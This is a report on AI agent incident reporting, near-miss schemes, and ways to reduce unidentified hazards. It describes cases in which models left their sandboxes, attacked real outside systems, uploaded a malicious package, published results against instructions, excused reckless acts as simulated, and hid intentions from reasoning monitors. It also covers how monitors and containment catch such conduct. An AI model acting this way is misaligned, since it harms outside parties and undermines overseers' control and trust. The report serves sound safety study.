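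Michael reported progress on national reporting standards on 12 November, according to Channel NewsAsia's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*. On 3 December, officials met the companies that had signed the White House's voluntary AI accord. Channel NewsAsia's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) lists the deadlines they set. By the end of 2026, each company is to form an internal team and hire an outside auditor to monitor the safety of its models. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum standards for internal controls, and an independent committee of its board should aim to have met to review compliance. None of these steps requires a company to report incidents to anyone outside it.

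NIST, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published the most detailed federal text, a set of ten voluntary practices, on 16 October. It focuses on training and evaluation, where the known breaches occurred. The agencies ask companies to share control incidents and near misses with NIST's AI centre and the NSA after meeting any legal duties. The National Law Review says these reports should concentrate on what the agent did without permission and why, even if it compromised no system. Companies should also notify organisations whose systems the agent used to reach its target. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* adds that companies should publish details as early as feasible, where appropriate.

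In a TechRadar opinion piece, the co-founder of a security company objects that the practices are written for developers and offer little to the organisations that agents attack. He counts roughly 30 disclosed cases from four developers between July and October, and says about half reached an outside party. His own tally is over 80, but he doesn't list the cases. A victim also has evidence the developer lacks, such as records of which accounts the agent used, so a system that takes reports only from developers will miss some of it.

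The government's ability to handle the reports is uncertain. NIST's centre, CAISSI (formerly CAISI), has a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. In November it had no permanent head and had stopped publishing its research, according to the Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). Two former officials told the AP that the centre's staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. A developer might hesitate to send a candid report without knowing who will read it.

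### Crash reports for automated cars

Makers of automated cars have had to report incidents for longer than other AI developers. In June 2021 the US road-safety agency, NHTSA, ordered manufacturers and operators to report crashes in which an automated system was active during the crash or in the 30 seconds before it. The order covers both self-driving cars and driver-assistance systems, which steer and brake while the driver stays responsible.

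At first, companies had to report the most serious crashes within a day, including any in which someone died or needed hospital treatment, an airbag opened, a car had to be towed away, or the car hit a pedestrian or cyclist. For self-driving cars, they also had to report minor crashes monthly. In June 2025 NHTSA extended the one-day deadline to five days. It also stopped requiring reports of crashes of driver-assistance cars in which towing was the only reason to report, and of minor crashes of self-driving cars with property damage below $1,000. A fall in reports after that date would therefore not show that the cars had become safer.

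These thresholds are much more precise than "serious harm". An airbag has either opened or not, so two companies should classify the same crash the same way. But they must first learn that the crash happened. NHTSA's first data on driver-assistance systems, published in June 2022, contained 392 crashes, of which 273 (70%) involved Teslas. Tesla had many such cars on the road, and they sent crash data to the company automatically. Other manufacturers often heard of a crash only if a customer complained. NHTSA warned against using the data to compare companies, partly for this reason and partly because it had no figures for the distance driven.

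Companies have also sent reports that were late or incomplete. In August 2025 NHTSA began examining why Tesla had submitted many reports several months after the crashes. Tesla blamed a fault in its data collection, which it said it had fixed. In October 2023 a Cruise self-driving car hit a pedestrian whom another car had thrown into its path, and then dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise's first reports to NHTSA left out the dragging, and the company later agreed to pay a $1.5 million penalty. NHTSA could establish the omission because there was an injured person and video of the crash. A regulator would find it much harder to notice that a report about an AI agent had left out a step if only the developer held the log.

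The order covers only crashes. In autumn 2025 a school district in Austin, Texas, used cameras on its buses to identify 19 cases of Waymo's self-driving cars illegally passing a stopped school bus. These cases revealed a serious hazard, but Waymo didn't have to report them under the order because nobody was hit. Waymo then recalled the software to fix the hazard.

### The case for near-miss reports

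GovAI recommends extending mandatory reports to near misses and to incidents during training, evaluation and internal use. A near miss can reveal the same hazard as an accident without anyone being harmed. Hoefer adds that a collection of such reports could show which controls fail repeatedly, which safeguards catch the failures, and which alarming test results rarely lead to harm.

The volume of reports could be a problem. Suppose a developer's agents carry out a million tasks a day, and safeguards block a dangerous action in one task out of 10,000. The developer would have to file 36,500 reports a year. If an official spent two hours on each, this would take about 43 full-time staff for one company. But if 95% of the cases repeated a known failure, the developer could send those as monthly totals and write individual reports only for the other 1,825, which two or three officials could read.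 The totals should include the number of tasks the agents carried out, so that officials can calculate a rate.

NASA's confidential reporting scheme for pilots receives around 100,000 reports a year, so a large number of reports can be manageable. Its analysts screen every report but examine only some in detail.

A vague definition would distort near-miss totals. Under the federal definition, companies have to judge whether the risk of an incident was foreseeable or imminent. If a website refuses an agent's request and the agent gives up, one developer might report a near miss and another might consider it normal. Their totals could differ by a factor of a hundred even if their agents behaved identically.

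Precise triggers, like airbag deployment in crash reporting, would reduce the difference. A rule could require a report whenever an agent uses a password nobody gave it, contacts a computer outside its permitted list, or tries to switch off a monitor. Developers could detect these events automatically. Such triggers would miss other hazards, such as an agent sending a harmful message through a service it is allowed to use, so staff would still need a way to report cases that fit no trigger.

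Some companies might also file reports for show. Developers already copy the risk sections of model cards from one another, and they could do the same with summaries for a regulator. A regulator could check for this by having auditors search a company's records for incidents and see which ones it had reported, as inspectors did in American hospitals. The auditors that the accord's signatories are due to hire could do these checks if their contracts allow it.

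### Protection for those who report

A candid report describes what failed, who knew about it and when. Hoefer points out that this information is useful for preventing the next incident but could also help someone suing or prosecuting the company. Lawyers may therefore try to keep the most informative documents confidential. A law firm writing in the National Law Review suggests that companies carry out investigations under a lawyer's direction where appropriate, so that legal privilege protects the results.

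GovAI proposes testing safe harbours, which give a company some legal protection in return for an early and honest report. IAPS's *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* also recommends protection from liability arising from taking part in a reporting scheme. For a voluntary scheme, it suggests that developers pay a deposit upfront and get it back in stages as long as they participate in good faith.

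The comparison with aviation supports only part of this. NASA's scheme protects individual pilots from a fine or suspension, under strict conditions. It doesn't stop injured passengers from suing an airline. Shielding an AI company from lawsuits by its victims would therefore go far beyond the aviation model, although protecting an engineer who reports a colleague's mistake would be close to it. A narrower safe harbour could bar courts from using the report itself as evidence while leaving the underlying logs available. Victims could still prove their case, and the company would have less reason to hide what it had learned.

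Wei and Heim found that reporting schemes rarely both help an industry learn and hold companies accountable. People won't volunteer mistakes to an agency that may fine them. Wei and Heim suggest separate systems, such as a confidential one for learning and another that lets citizens trigger an official audit. This would also limit the damage if a safe harbour were too generous, because it wouldn't cover information from the second system.

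Matias and Zhang argue that New York's law also gives some organisations an incentive to avoid reporting. They recommend making reports cheaper and setting strict rules for conflicts of interest.

### Details that could help attackers

A report may describe a security hole that nobody has fixed or a way to mislead a monitor. Publishing it immediately could help someone repeat the attack, but keeping it secret prevents other developers from protecting themselves. Software companies have a similar problem with security flaws, and they usually give the maker of the software time to fix a flaw before publishing it. An AI developer could send the full report to a regulator, warn the affected companies immediately, and publish the details after the problem is fixed.

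Some developers, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, already have an agreement to exchange sensitive information about vulnerabilities, threats involving unauthorised access to advanced models, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm, according to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025). How the companies use the agreement is unclear. Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) calls for timely warnings to those who can act on them and includes loss of control among the risks it covers.

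Such a channel would have suited the breaches during Irregular's tests, which four developers announced separately. A regulator could also give each event a reference number that the developer, the supplier and the victim all use. People could then match the reports without publishing the victim's name, and analysts could calculate the overlap between sources.

### What a report should contain

Investigators need to know why an agent acted as it did, and public databases rarely contain the necessary evidence. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* identifies three kinds of information that can help. For Anthropic's visa applications, they could answer questions such as these:

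| Information | Questions about the visa applications |
|---|---|
| Activity logs, including inputs, reasoning and actions | Did the model notice that it had moved from the practice form to a real one? |
| Documents about the system and access to it | Did its instructions forbid real websites, and had training rewarded it for finishing at any cost? |
| Information about the tools | Why could its browser open the State Department's website, and did the failed page show a clear error? |

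The paper distinguishes between what a developer should put in every report and what it should keep in case investigators ask. This would keep reports short and limit the spread of private information. Logs matter most early on because they are the easiest to lose. System documents can help explain a whole class of incidents, but the cause may still be unclear. After an April 2025 update made OpenAI's GPT-4o excessively flattering, the company concluded that several changes that each looked beneficial might have caused the problem together.

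A model's written reasoning can also mislead investigators. The paper cites an experiment in which training that penalised a model for thinking about cheating led it to hide its intentions. The federal practices therefore advise verifying the key facts and cross-checking them with models from a different family. They also recommend keeping timestamped, tamper-resistant logs and copies of the model's weights and test environment. A developer can replay the incident to check that the repaired controls would now stop it.

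Anthropic could find its January breach only because it still had the old transcripts. The EU code asks developers to keep incident documentation for at least five years, but this doesn't help if they delete the logs before anyone recognises the incident. GovAI wants rules to specify which data developers must preserve, and such rules would have to cover ordinary runs as well as known incidents. They would also have to allow for privacy laws, which can require companies to delete personal data.

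Common formats would make reports easier to combine. According to ExecutiveGov, participants in NIST's May workshop asked for them, and for contracts that state when suppliers must notify customers. NIST plans to revise its general guide to incident response. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* says that one part may cover cyberattacks on AI systems, and another may cover misuse, malfunctions and other unintended actions. The second part would help with cases such as the false police tip, which involved no attack on a computer.

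### Evidence from nine industries

Wei and Heim compared incident reporting schemes in nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare. They looked at each scheme's goals, who reports to whom, which events count, whether reports are mandatory, whether the reporter stays anonymous, and what happens after a report. Because they chose industries with well-established schemes, the comparison can show which features are common but not whether any of them prevents accidents.

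The evidence is best for collecting reports from several groups of people. Wei and Heim cite a study of collisions between commercial aircraft and wildlife, mostly birds, which estimated that 91% reached the US aviation regulator's database. Air traffic staff contributed 7% of all reports and added information to another 7% that also came from other people. In a study of an emergency department, patients, their families and the hospital's risk managers helped identify incidents that staff had not reported. There is also evidence from AI, where outsiders found OpenAI's agents on the German wiki before the company had said anything about them.

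It is less clear whether reports should be mandatory. CSET's *Explainer for “An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting”* says that voluntary reports in healthcare missed incidents, and recommends combining mandatory reports from companies with voluntary ones and reports from the public. But the wildlife scheme is mainly voluntary and still reaches 91%, whereas American hospitals reported only five of the 15 events in the inspectors' 2018 sample that they were required to report. Bird strikes are easy to recognise and rarely anyone's fault, which probably matters more than whether the law requires a report. Incidents with AI agents usually lack both advantages. A legal duty could still help by giving a regulator grounds to inspect a company's records.

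The usual advice on encouraging people to report has weaker support. CNA's *Maximizing Mishap Prevention Through Effective Near Miss Reporting* (2025) recommends anonymity, a culture without blame and short forms, and calls these practices "promising" because the project didn't test them against data. They could plausibly work for AI developers too, but the argument for that rests on analogy.

Developers could test some of this advice. A company with 40 engineering teams could give a short reporting form to 20 of them, chosen at random, and a long one to the others. It could then search every team's logs for incidents in the same way and compare the share that each group had reported.

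## Reducing hazards that nobody has identified

Even the best reporting scheme covers only events that somebody has noticed. To reduce other hazards, a developer can search for them and fix the ones it finds. It can also limit the harm that hazards cause, which helps even with hazards that nobody finds.

### Relatives of a known incident

An incident shows one setting in which a hazard caused trouble. A developer can look for others by changing one condition of the incident at a time.

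After Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had nearly the same name as the fictional target of its exercise, Anthropic restarted the model from points in the transcript and edited the evidence it saw. With no edits, the model accessed the company's systems in 69% of restarts, mostly just to read pages or data. With a record showing that the company had existed for years, the rate was 67%. A notice that access was not permitted lowered it to 23%, and an explicit note from the operator lowered it to zero. The model already knew that the company was real but assumed that it had permission. Anthropic should therefore look for related failures in tasks where permission is unclear.

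Anthropic also built simulated tasks similar to the incidents. One was a hacking exercise that a model could solve only by going outside the permitted systems. Others were ordinary software engineering, data and server operations tasks that a model could not finish without leaving its sandbox.

| Model | Severely harmful action in the hacking exercise | Attempt to leave the sandbox in ordinary tasks |
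|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

The last column shows that the hazard isn't limited to cybersecurity. The two columns also rank the models differently, so testing a model in one setting is a poor substitute for testing it in a related one. Sonnet 4.6 looks fairly safe in the hacking exercise but was the most likely to try to leave its sandbox. Mythos 5.1 never tried to leave but did severe harm in a third of the exercises.

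These rates don't apply to real use, because an automated tester was trying to provoke the behaviour. In every harmful run of the hacking exercise, the model also correctly wrote that something about the situation was fake, so the test may partly measure what models do when they recognise a simulation.

In a test based on a simplified version of the attack on Hugging Face, none of the eight models attacked. The test could detect this behaviour, since a version of Opus 4.8 that Anthropic had trained to cheat on tasks carried out the attack in 38% of runs.

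Anthropic then searched its training records for cases where a model excused reckless or dishonest actions by saying that the situation was simulated. It found them in about one in 4,000 of Mythos 5's training episodes. In some of these episodes, a flaw in the task had made the intended solution unavailable, and the model tried guessing passwords or making up data instead. The websites really were simulated, so nobody was harmed, but the search showed that impossible tasks could trigger the behaviour outside hacking exercises too.

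### A new version against the old one

A developer can run the same tests on a new model and its predecessor, and investigate any behavior that has become more common. OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra after such a comparison. According to thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, which quotes the Wall Street Journal, the model was less honest than GPT-6 Astra about what it had done and went ahead with tasks without asking for permission.

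A developer can also detect a change by comparing models and then dismiss it. Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5. The first version's training included tasks that rewarded the model for giving up when a legitimate obstacle made success impossible. The second version's training left these tasks out and penalised unnecessary questions. The second version scored slightly worse on alignment tests, but the difference was within the variation that Anthropic had seen between training runs. Employees found it much more usable, so Anthropic chose it as the final model. Anthropic now says that leaving out the tasks was a mistake and probably contributed to the model's unusually poor alignment.

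With more test runs, a developer can distinguish small changes from chance variation between runs, though not from variation between training attempts. If a behaviour rises from 1% to 2% of runs, the developer needs about 2,300 runs of each version for an 80% chance of detecting the rise. For a rise from 1 to 2 in 100,000, it needs about 2.4 million. Comparing versions is therefore much better at detecting changes in common behaviour than in rare behaviour.

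They also require someone to measure the right thing. After the incidents, Anthropic wrote 12 scenarios to test for biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way justifies continuing. On a scale from 1 to 10 (10 is worst), the earlier Mythos Preview averaged about 2.4 and Mythos 5 about 4. Anthropic could have measured the increase before release, but it wasn't tracking biased reasoning closely at the time. The comparison may exaggerate the difference, because Anthropic chose scenarios that had brought out the behaviour in Mythos 5 and other models.

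### Inside the model

A model's internal activity could reveal a tendency that has not yet affected anything it writes or does. There is still little evidence that researchers can find unknown hazards this way.

When Anthropic investigated the research model that had broken into an outside system, it used a tool that describes a model's internal activity in words. Anthropic asked the model 300 times whether it would continue if it knew for certain that its target was real. The model answered no 225 times, but in 210 of those cases it continued with the task, usually arguing that the target was simulated. Using the tool, Anthropic found a stable sign of rationalisation in 10 of the 210 cases, or about 5%.

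Anthropic found no reliable sign in answers where the model accepted that the target was real and stopped. If these answers were the other 15 of the 225, the contrast means little, because a sign that appears in 5% of answers would be missing from all 15 about half the time. Anthropic says this kind of evidence only weakly supports its conclusions. It was also trying to explain a known incident, which is easier than finding a hazard nobody suspects.

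Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes OpenAI classifiers that check a model's internal activity at every step as it writes and pass possible problems to automated investigators. Because these classifiers learn from examples, they will probably work best on behaviour that resembles something OpenAI has already seen. Goodfire, a company that studies model internals, may provide a more open-ended search. It is one of four outside assessors that signed agreements with OpenAI on 16 November 2026, and its researchers are to help monitor and debug training runs, according to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

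### Searchers with different methods

The other three assessors are METR, Transluce and Apollo Research. Apollo will have a team of six inside OpenAI for four months to look for signs that models covertly work against their developer. Four assessors who examine different evidence should miss fewer hazards than four who repeat the same tests, as the calculations with planted flaws suggested. It is too early to say how many hazards the four will find.

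OpenAI has its strongest models continuously try to break out of its research systems. Singh reports in *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* that two outside safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research, still found several new vulnerabilities in those systems.

Copies of one model that start from different ideas may soon end up searching in similar ways. Chen, Wen and Kirchner, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026), had teams of five AI agents look for ways to make a small model resist jailbreaks. They measured the variety of each team's methods on a scale from 0 (all methods belong to one family) to 3 (the team uses eight families equally). Teams whose members started from five different human ideas scored 1.9, compared with 1.5 for teams that shared one idea. This advantage disappeared within about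 20 methods, and later in the search all teams scored around 0.4.

These agents were looking for repairs, and they could see each other's results, which probably encouraged them to converge. But a developer that uses many copies of one model to look for hazards should check whether the copies are still searching in different places after the first few hours. It could also have some copies work without seeing the others' findings.

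### A hazard that the pilot misses

Suppose an agent has an unknown hazard that causes an incident once in 100,000 runs. The developer tries it out in a pilot of 100,000 runs, in which we would expect one incident. The probability of seeing none is

(1 − 1/100,000)^100,000 ≈ 37%

The developer would then see no incidents in the pilot and might release the agent to everyone. At 10 million runs a day, the agent would cause about 100 incidents a day. If reviewers recognise only half of the incidents, the chance that they find none in the pilot rises to 61%.

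An intermediate stage would help a great deal. A single day at 1 million runs would almost certainly include at least one incident, and we would expect about ten. How much harm this prevents depends on how quickly the developer notices:

| Runs per day | Expected incidents in a day | Expected incidents if the developer takes a week to notice |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 1 | 7 |
| 1 million | 10 | 70 |
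| 10 million | 100 | 700 |

Staged release reveals a hazard only if the early users do the things that trigger it. If an agent fails only on hospital records, a pilot among software engineers will not reveal the failure, however long the pilot runs.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how OpenAI found failures that its existing tests had not revealed. OpenAI had given a few employees monitored access to a model designed to work alone for long periods, and the model did things it shouldn't have done. OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new tests, retrained the model, added a monitor that follows a whole task instead of single actions, and then restored limited access. It reports that models that improved on the new tests also behaved more safely in use.

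OpenAI tested the new safeguards by replaying some of the tasks in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more than before, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. One of the missed actions was a command to end every program the model was allowed to end on a machine, which had no effect only because it timed out. This was a near miss by this report's definitions, and a low severity rating based on the outcome could hide a serious hazard.

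### Permissions and operating conditions

A limit on what an agent can reach limits the harm from a failure, whatever the cause. If the online shop's coding agent can change at most 100 customer records a day, it can damage no more than 100 a day, whether it misunderstood a request, read a malicious web page or failed for a reason nobody had imagined.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says the company now trains its most advanced models without live internet access. It relies most on such containment during training, when it knows least about how a model will behave. As more people get access to the model, the company relies more on the model's alignment and on controls in the product.

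Restrictions can fail too. Anthropic believes its four cybersecurity incidents would not have happened if the test environments had been offline as intended. In September 2026, a faulty setting let a model that OpenAI was training reach the internet. A monitor flagged this within 15 minutes and a person began to review it three minutes later, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. The monitor limited the consequences of a fault that OpenAI didn't know about.

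Developers can also restrict the conditions in which a system works, as makers of automated cars do when they let a car drive itself only on certain roads. For an agent, one such condition is task length. Opus 4.7 found the real company only at action 1,816 of 2,074, so a limit of 1,000 actions would have prevented that attack. But the research model began attacking neighbouring systems around action 764, and Mythos 5 had committed to its harmful plan by action 67. A limit low enough to stop all three would also rule out most useful long tasks.

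A less restrictive measure would be to give models a reliable way to end a run. The early version of Opus 4.6 accidentally made its task impossible and tried to end the run, but a faulty setting kept the command from working. It tried seven more times before the run ended, and in the meantime it broke into outside systems. A working stop command might have prevented the incident, even though nobody had foreseen what the model would do without one.

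### Unfamiliar inputs

A system can compare each new input with those in its training and tests, and treat the least similar ones with more caution. Suppose the agent with 10 million runs a day flags the most unusual 0.1%, and these include 60 of the 100 runs that would cause an incident. Having people review each of the 10,000 flagged runs for five minutes would take over 800 hours a day. In those runs, the developer could instead let the agent read data but not change anything. This would prevent most of the 60 incidents if they involve changes to data, but it would also make about 9,940 harmless runs less useful.

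The other 40 incidents would occur in runs that look ordinary, because unfamiliarity is an imperfect sign of danger. The research model's attack looked so much like a normal security exercise that one of Anthropic's monitors blocked only a few of its actions.

It can be easier to look for activity that contradicts the intended set-up. Anthropic had told its models that they had no internet access, so any connection to an outside address was a sign that something was wrong. A live monitor can stop such a run even if nobody knows why the connection exists or what the model intends.

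The same principle applies to alerts that people don't understand. Help Net Security reports that OpenAI's teams are expected to pause an activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert about a critical security boundary is false. The team therefore doesn't have to identify the hazard before pausing.

### Actions that cannot be undone

If the shop keeps deleted records for 30 days, it can undo any mistaken deletion that someone notices within that time, whatever the cause. Developers can also hold large payments for a day or have agents draft messages instead of sending them.

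Many actions are only partly reversible. Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, which removed it in less than an hour, but 15 systems had already installed it. OpenAI's long-running model posted its benchmark results on GitHub against instructions, and OpenAI quickly closed the post. By then, other participants had seen the new method, and six later record-setting entries cited it. The developer should require approval before an agent publishes anything, because deleting it afterwards doesn't undo what others have already installed or learned.

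### Ten failures with names

Once researchers have identified a failure and built a test for it, they can increasingly automate the repair. Chen and colleagues asked AI agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 to repair ten failures in small open models, including deception, flattery, privacy violations and compliance with jailbreaks. For each failure, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read the literature, proposed training methods and tried them out, with about 30 minutes of training for each method. A separate program scored the result on three to five benchmarks using the formula

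share of gap closed = (new score − old score)/(perfect score − old score)

A model that improved from 40% to 85% would have closed 75% of the gap. Methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities did not count.

The best methods reduced all ten failures, including on benchmarks that the agents had never seen. They also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. For deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap, compared with 20% for human researchers. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison, because the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 scored attempts, while the 28 human researchers had up to eight hours per idea and could not revise it after seeing results.

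They also had the smaller Claude Sonnet 5 repair an early version of Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, the repaired model scored 65% on alignment, close to the released model's 72%.

The researchers had chosen all ten failures and could already measure them, so none of this work involved discovering one. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the agents have nothing to improve without a benchmark. They are particularly concerned about failures that are too minor in today's models for anyone to build a test but could become dangerous in stronger ones. The study could still help with unknown hazards indirectly. An agent cost about $4 an hour and a human researcher $150, so a developer that automates repairs can have its researchers spend more time searching for unknown hazards.

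### The cause or only the tested form

A model that passes a test after a repair may have lost the underlying tendency or may only have learned to handle that kind of test. Chen and colleagues examined this by letting agents work with only one benchmark. For prompt injection, the best method closed 70.9% of the gap on that benchmark. It closed only 2.0% of the gap on a second benchmark for the same failure, and on a third the repaired model did worse than the original (−11.9%).

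They repeated the experiment with three jailbreak benchmarks and a separate team of agents for each. The typical agent closed between 24% and 79% of the gap on its own benchmark, but the winning methods produced almost no improvement on the others on average. Some rejected methods scored well by making the model refuse nearly everything. In the worst case, the model answered only 6% of harmless requests.

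Using several benchmarks at once led to repairs that carried over to new tests, but a higher score did not always mean a safer model. In open-ended audits for deception, where lower is better, the original model scored 7.5, a mid-ranked method scored 5.4, and the top-ranked method scored 5.7. The difference between the two methods is within the margin of error, so the extra effort to get from the middle to the top of the ranking brought no measurable benefit in these audits.

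OpenAI had some success addressing one cause of models going outside their instructions. It found that its models were worse at remembering instructions during long tasks, and training this ability helped its long-running model stay within its instructions for longer.

Anthropic found a way to reduce biased reasoning, although it found no single cause. It took a half-trained version of Mythos 5 with an average biased-reasoning score of 5.2 and continued its training with a wider range of tasks that reward respect for limits. The score fell to 2.8, compared with 4.1 for the finished Mythos 5. The training did not include the test scenarios. Biased reasoning was also less common in Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, although Anthropic had not been tracking it closely when it trained them. This is some of the best evidence that broad training can reduce a hazard nobody has identified.

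The version of Opus 4.8 that attacked the simulated Hugging Face had learned to cheat in flawed training tasks, so removing such tasks may prevent failures that nobody has listed.

To check whether a fix has removed the cause of an incident, a developer can split cases similar to the incident into two groups before starting the fix. It can train the model on one group and keep the other, preferably from different settings, for a final test. If the model improves only on the first group, the cause is probably still there.

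### When to stop searching

A team usually finds new hazards less often as a search continues. It can use this decline to estimate how many hazards are left, just as hunters removing frogs from a pond can use their shrinking catches to estimate how many frogs remain. But the estimate covers only hazards that the team's method can find, so the decline is a better reason to switch to another method than to release the model.

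Developers can set the conditions for releasing a model in advance, so that the decision depends less on how they feel at the time. With Mythos 5, Anthropic could have committed beforehand to running more tests after any drop in alignment scores, even one that might be noise. A later preference for the more usable version would then not have been enough to decide the release.

OpenAI held back training as well as releases in 2026. In August, it paused one type of training for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold while it gathered evidence from smaller ones, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*. Smaller runs are cheaper and easier to contain, but they can miss hazards that appear only at full scale. After the September internet access, OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable models, then resumed training on 1 October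 with stricter controls.

InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI's leaders propose requiring companies to show that their safeguards are adequate whenever a model is about to pass a set level of capability. The level would depend partly on how well the model predicts text. This trigger doesn't require anyone to name a hazard first. However, OpenAI's chief scientist acknowledges that the measure is hard to compare between companies and misses some improvements.

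### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a particular context. The idea comes from safety-critical industries (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026, *Clear, Compelling Arguments*). On 29 September 2026, OpenAI proposed initial guidelines for the stage of training in which models learn from rewards, and named safety cases as its long-term goal.

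According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, the guidelines cover alignment training, containment and monitoring. They don't cover the use of a model after training. Developers would attack their own sandboxes to find gaps and check training tasks for opportunities to cheat. They would store transcripts so that nobody can alter them and automatically pause a run after a serious alert. They would track how often a model recognises tests and set a rate at which they would halt further progress. OpenAI called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubted that they could soon be as rigorous as in aviation or nuclear power. In November, OpenAI said it had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before each new stage.

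A safety case can't show that no unknown hazards exist. In 2024, Anthropic researchers wrote that a mathematical guarantee of real-world safety was probably infeasible, and that a safety case should ideally put a limit on the probability of catastrophe. For ordinary harm, a developer can combine a limit on how often failures occur with a limit on how bad each one can be.

Suppose the shop's supplier has run its agent 300,000 times in a pilot without an incident. By the rule of three, the incident rate is probably no higher than 1 in 100,000. At 1 million runs a day, that is at most ten incidents a day on average. If the agent's permissions limit the loss from any incident to $500, the expected loss is at most $5,000 a day. The supplier can decide whether that loss is acceptable without knowing what the hazards are.

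The argument holds only if the limit on losses works and the pilot meets the usual conditions for the rule of three, such as that the new customers use the agent in much the same way as it was used in the pilot. The supplier should write these assumptions into the case, along with the events that would invalidate it. Giving the agent access to email would be one such event, because neither the 300,000 runs nor the $500 limit applies to what the agent might send. The supplier would then need a new pilot.
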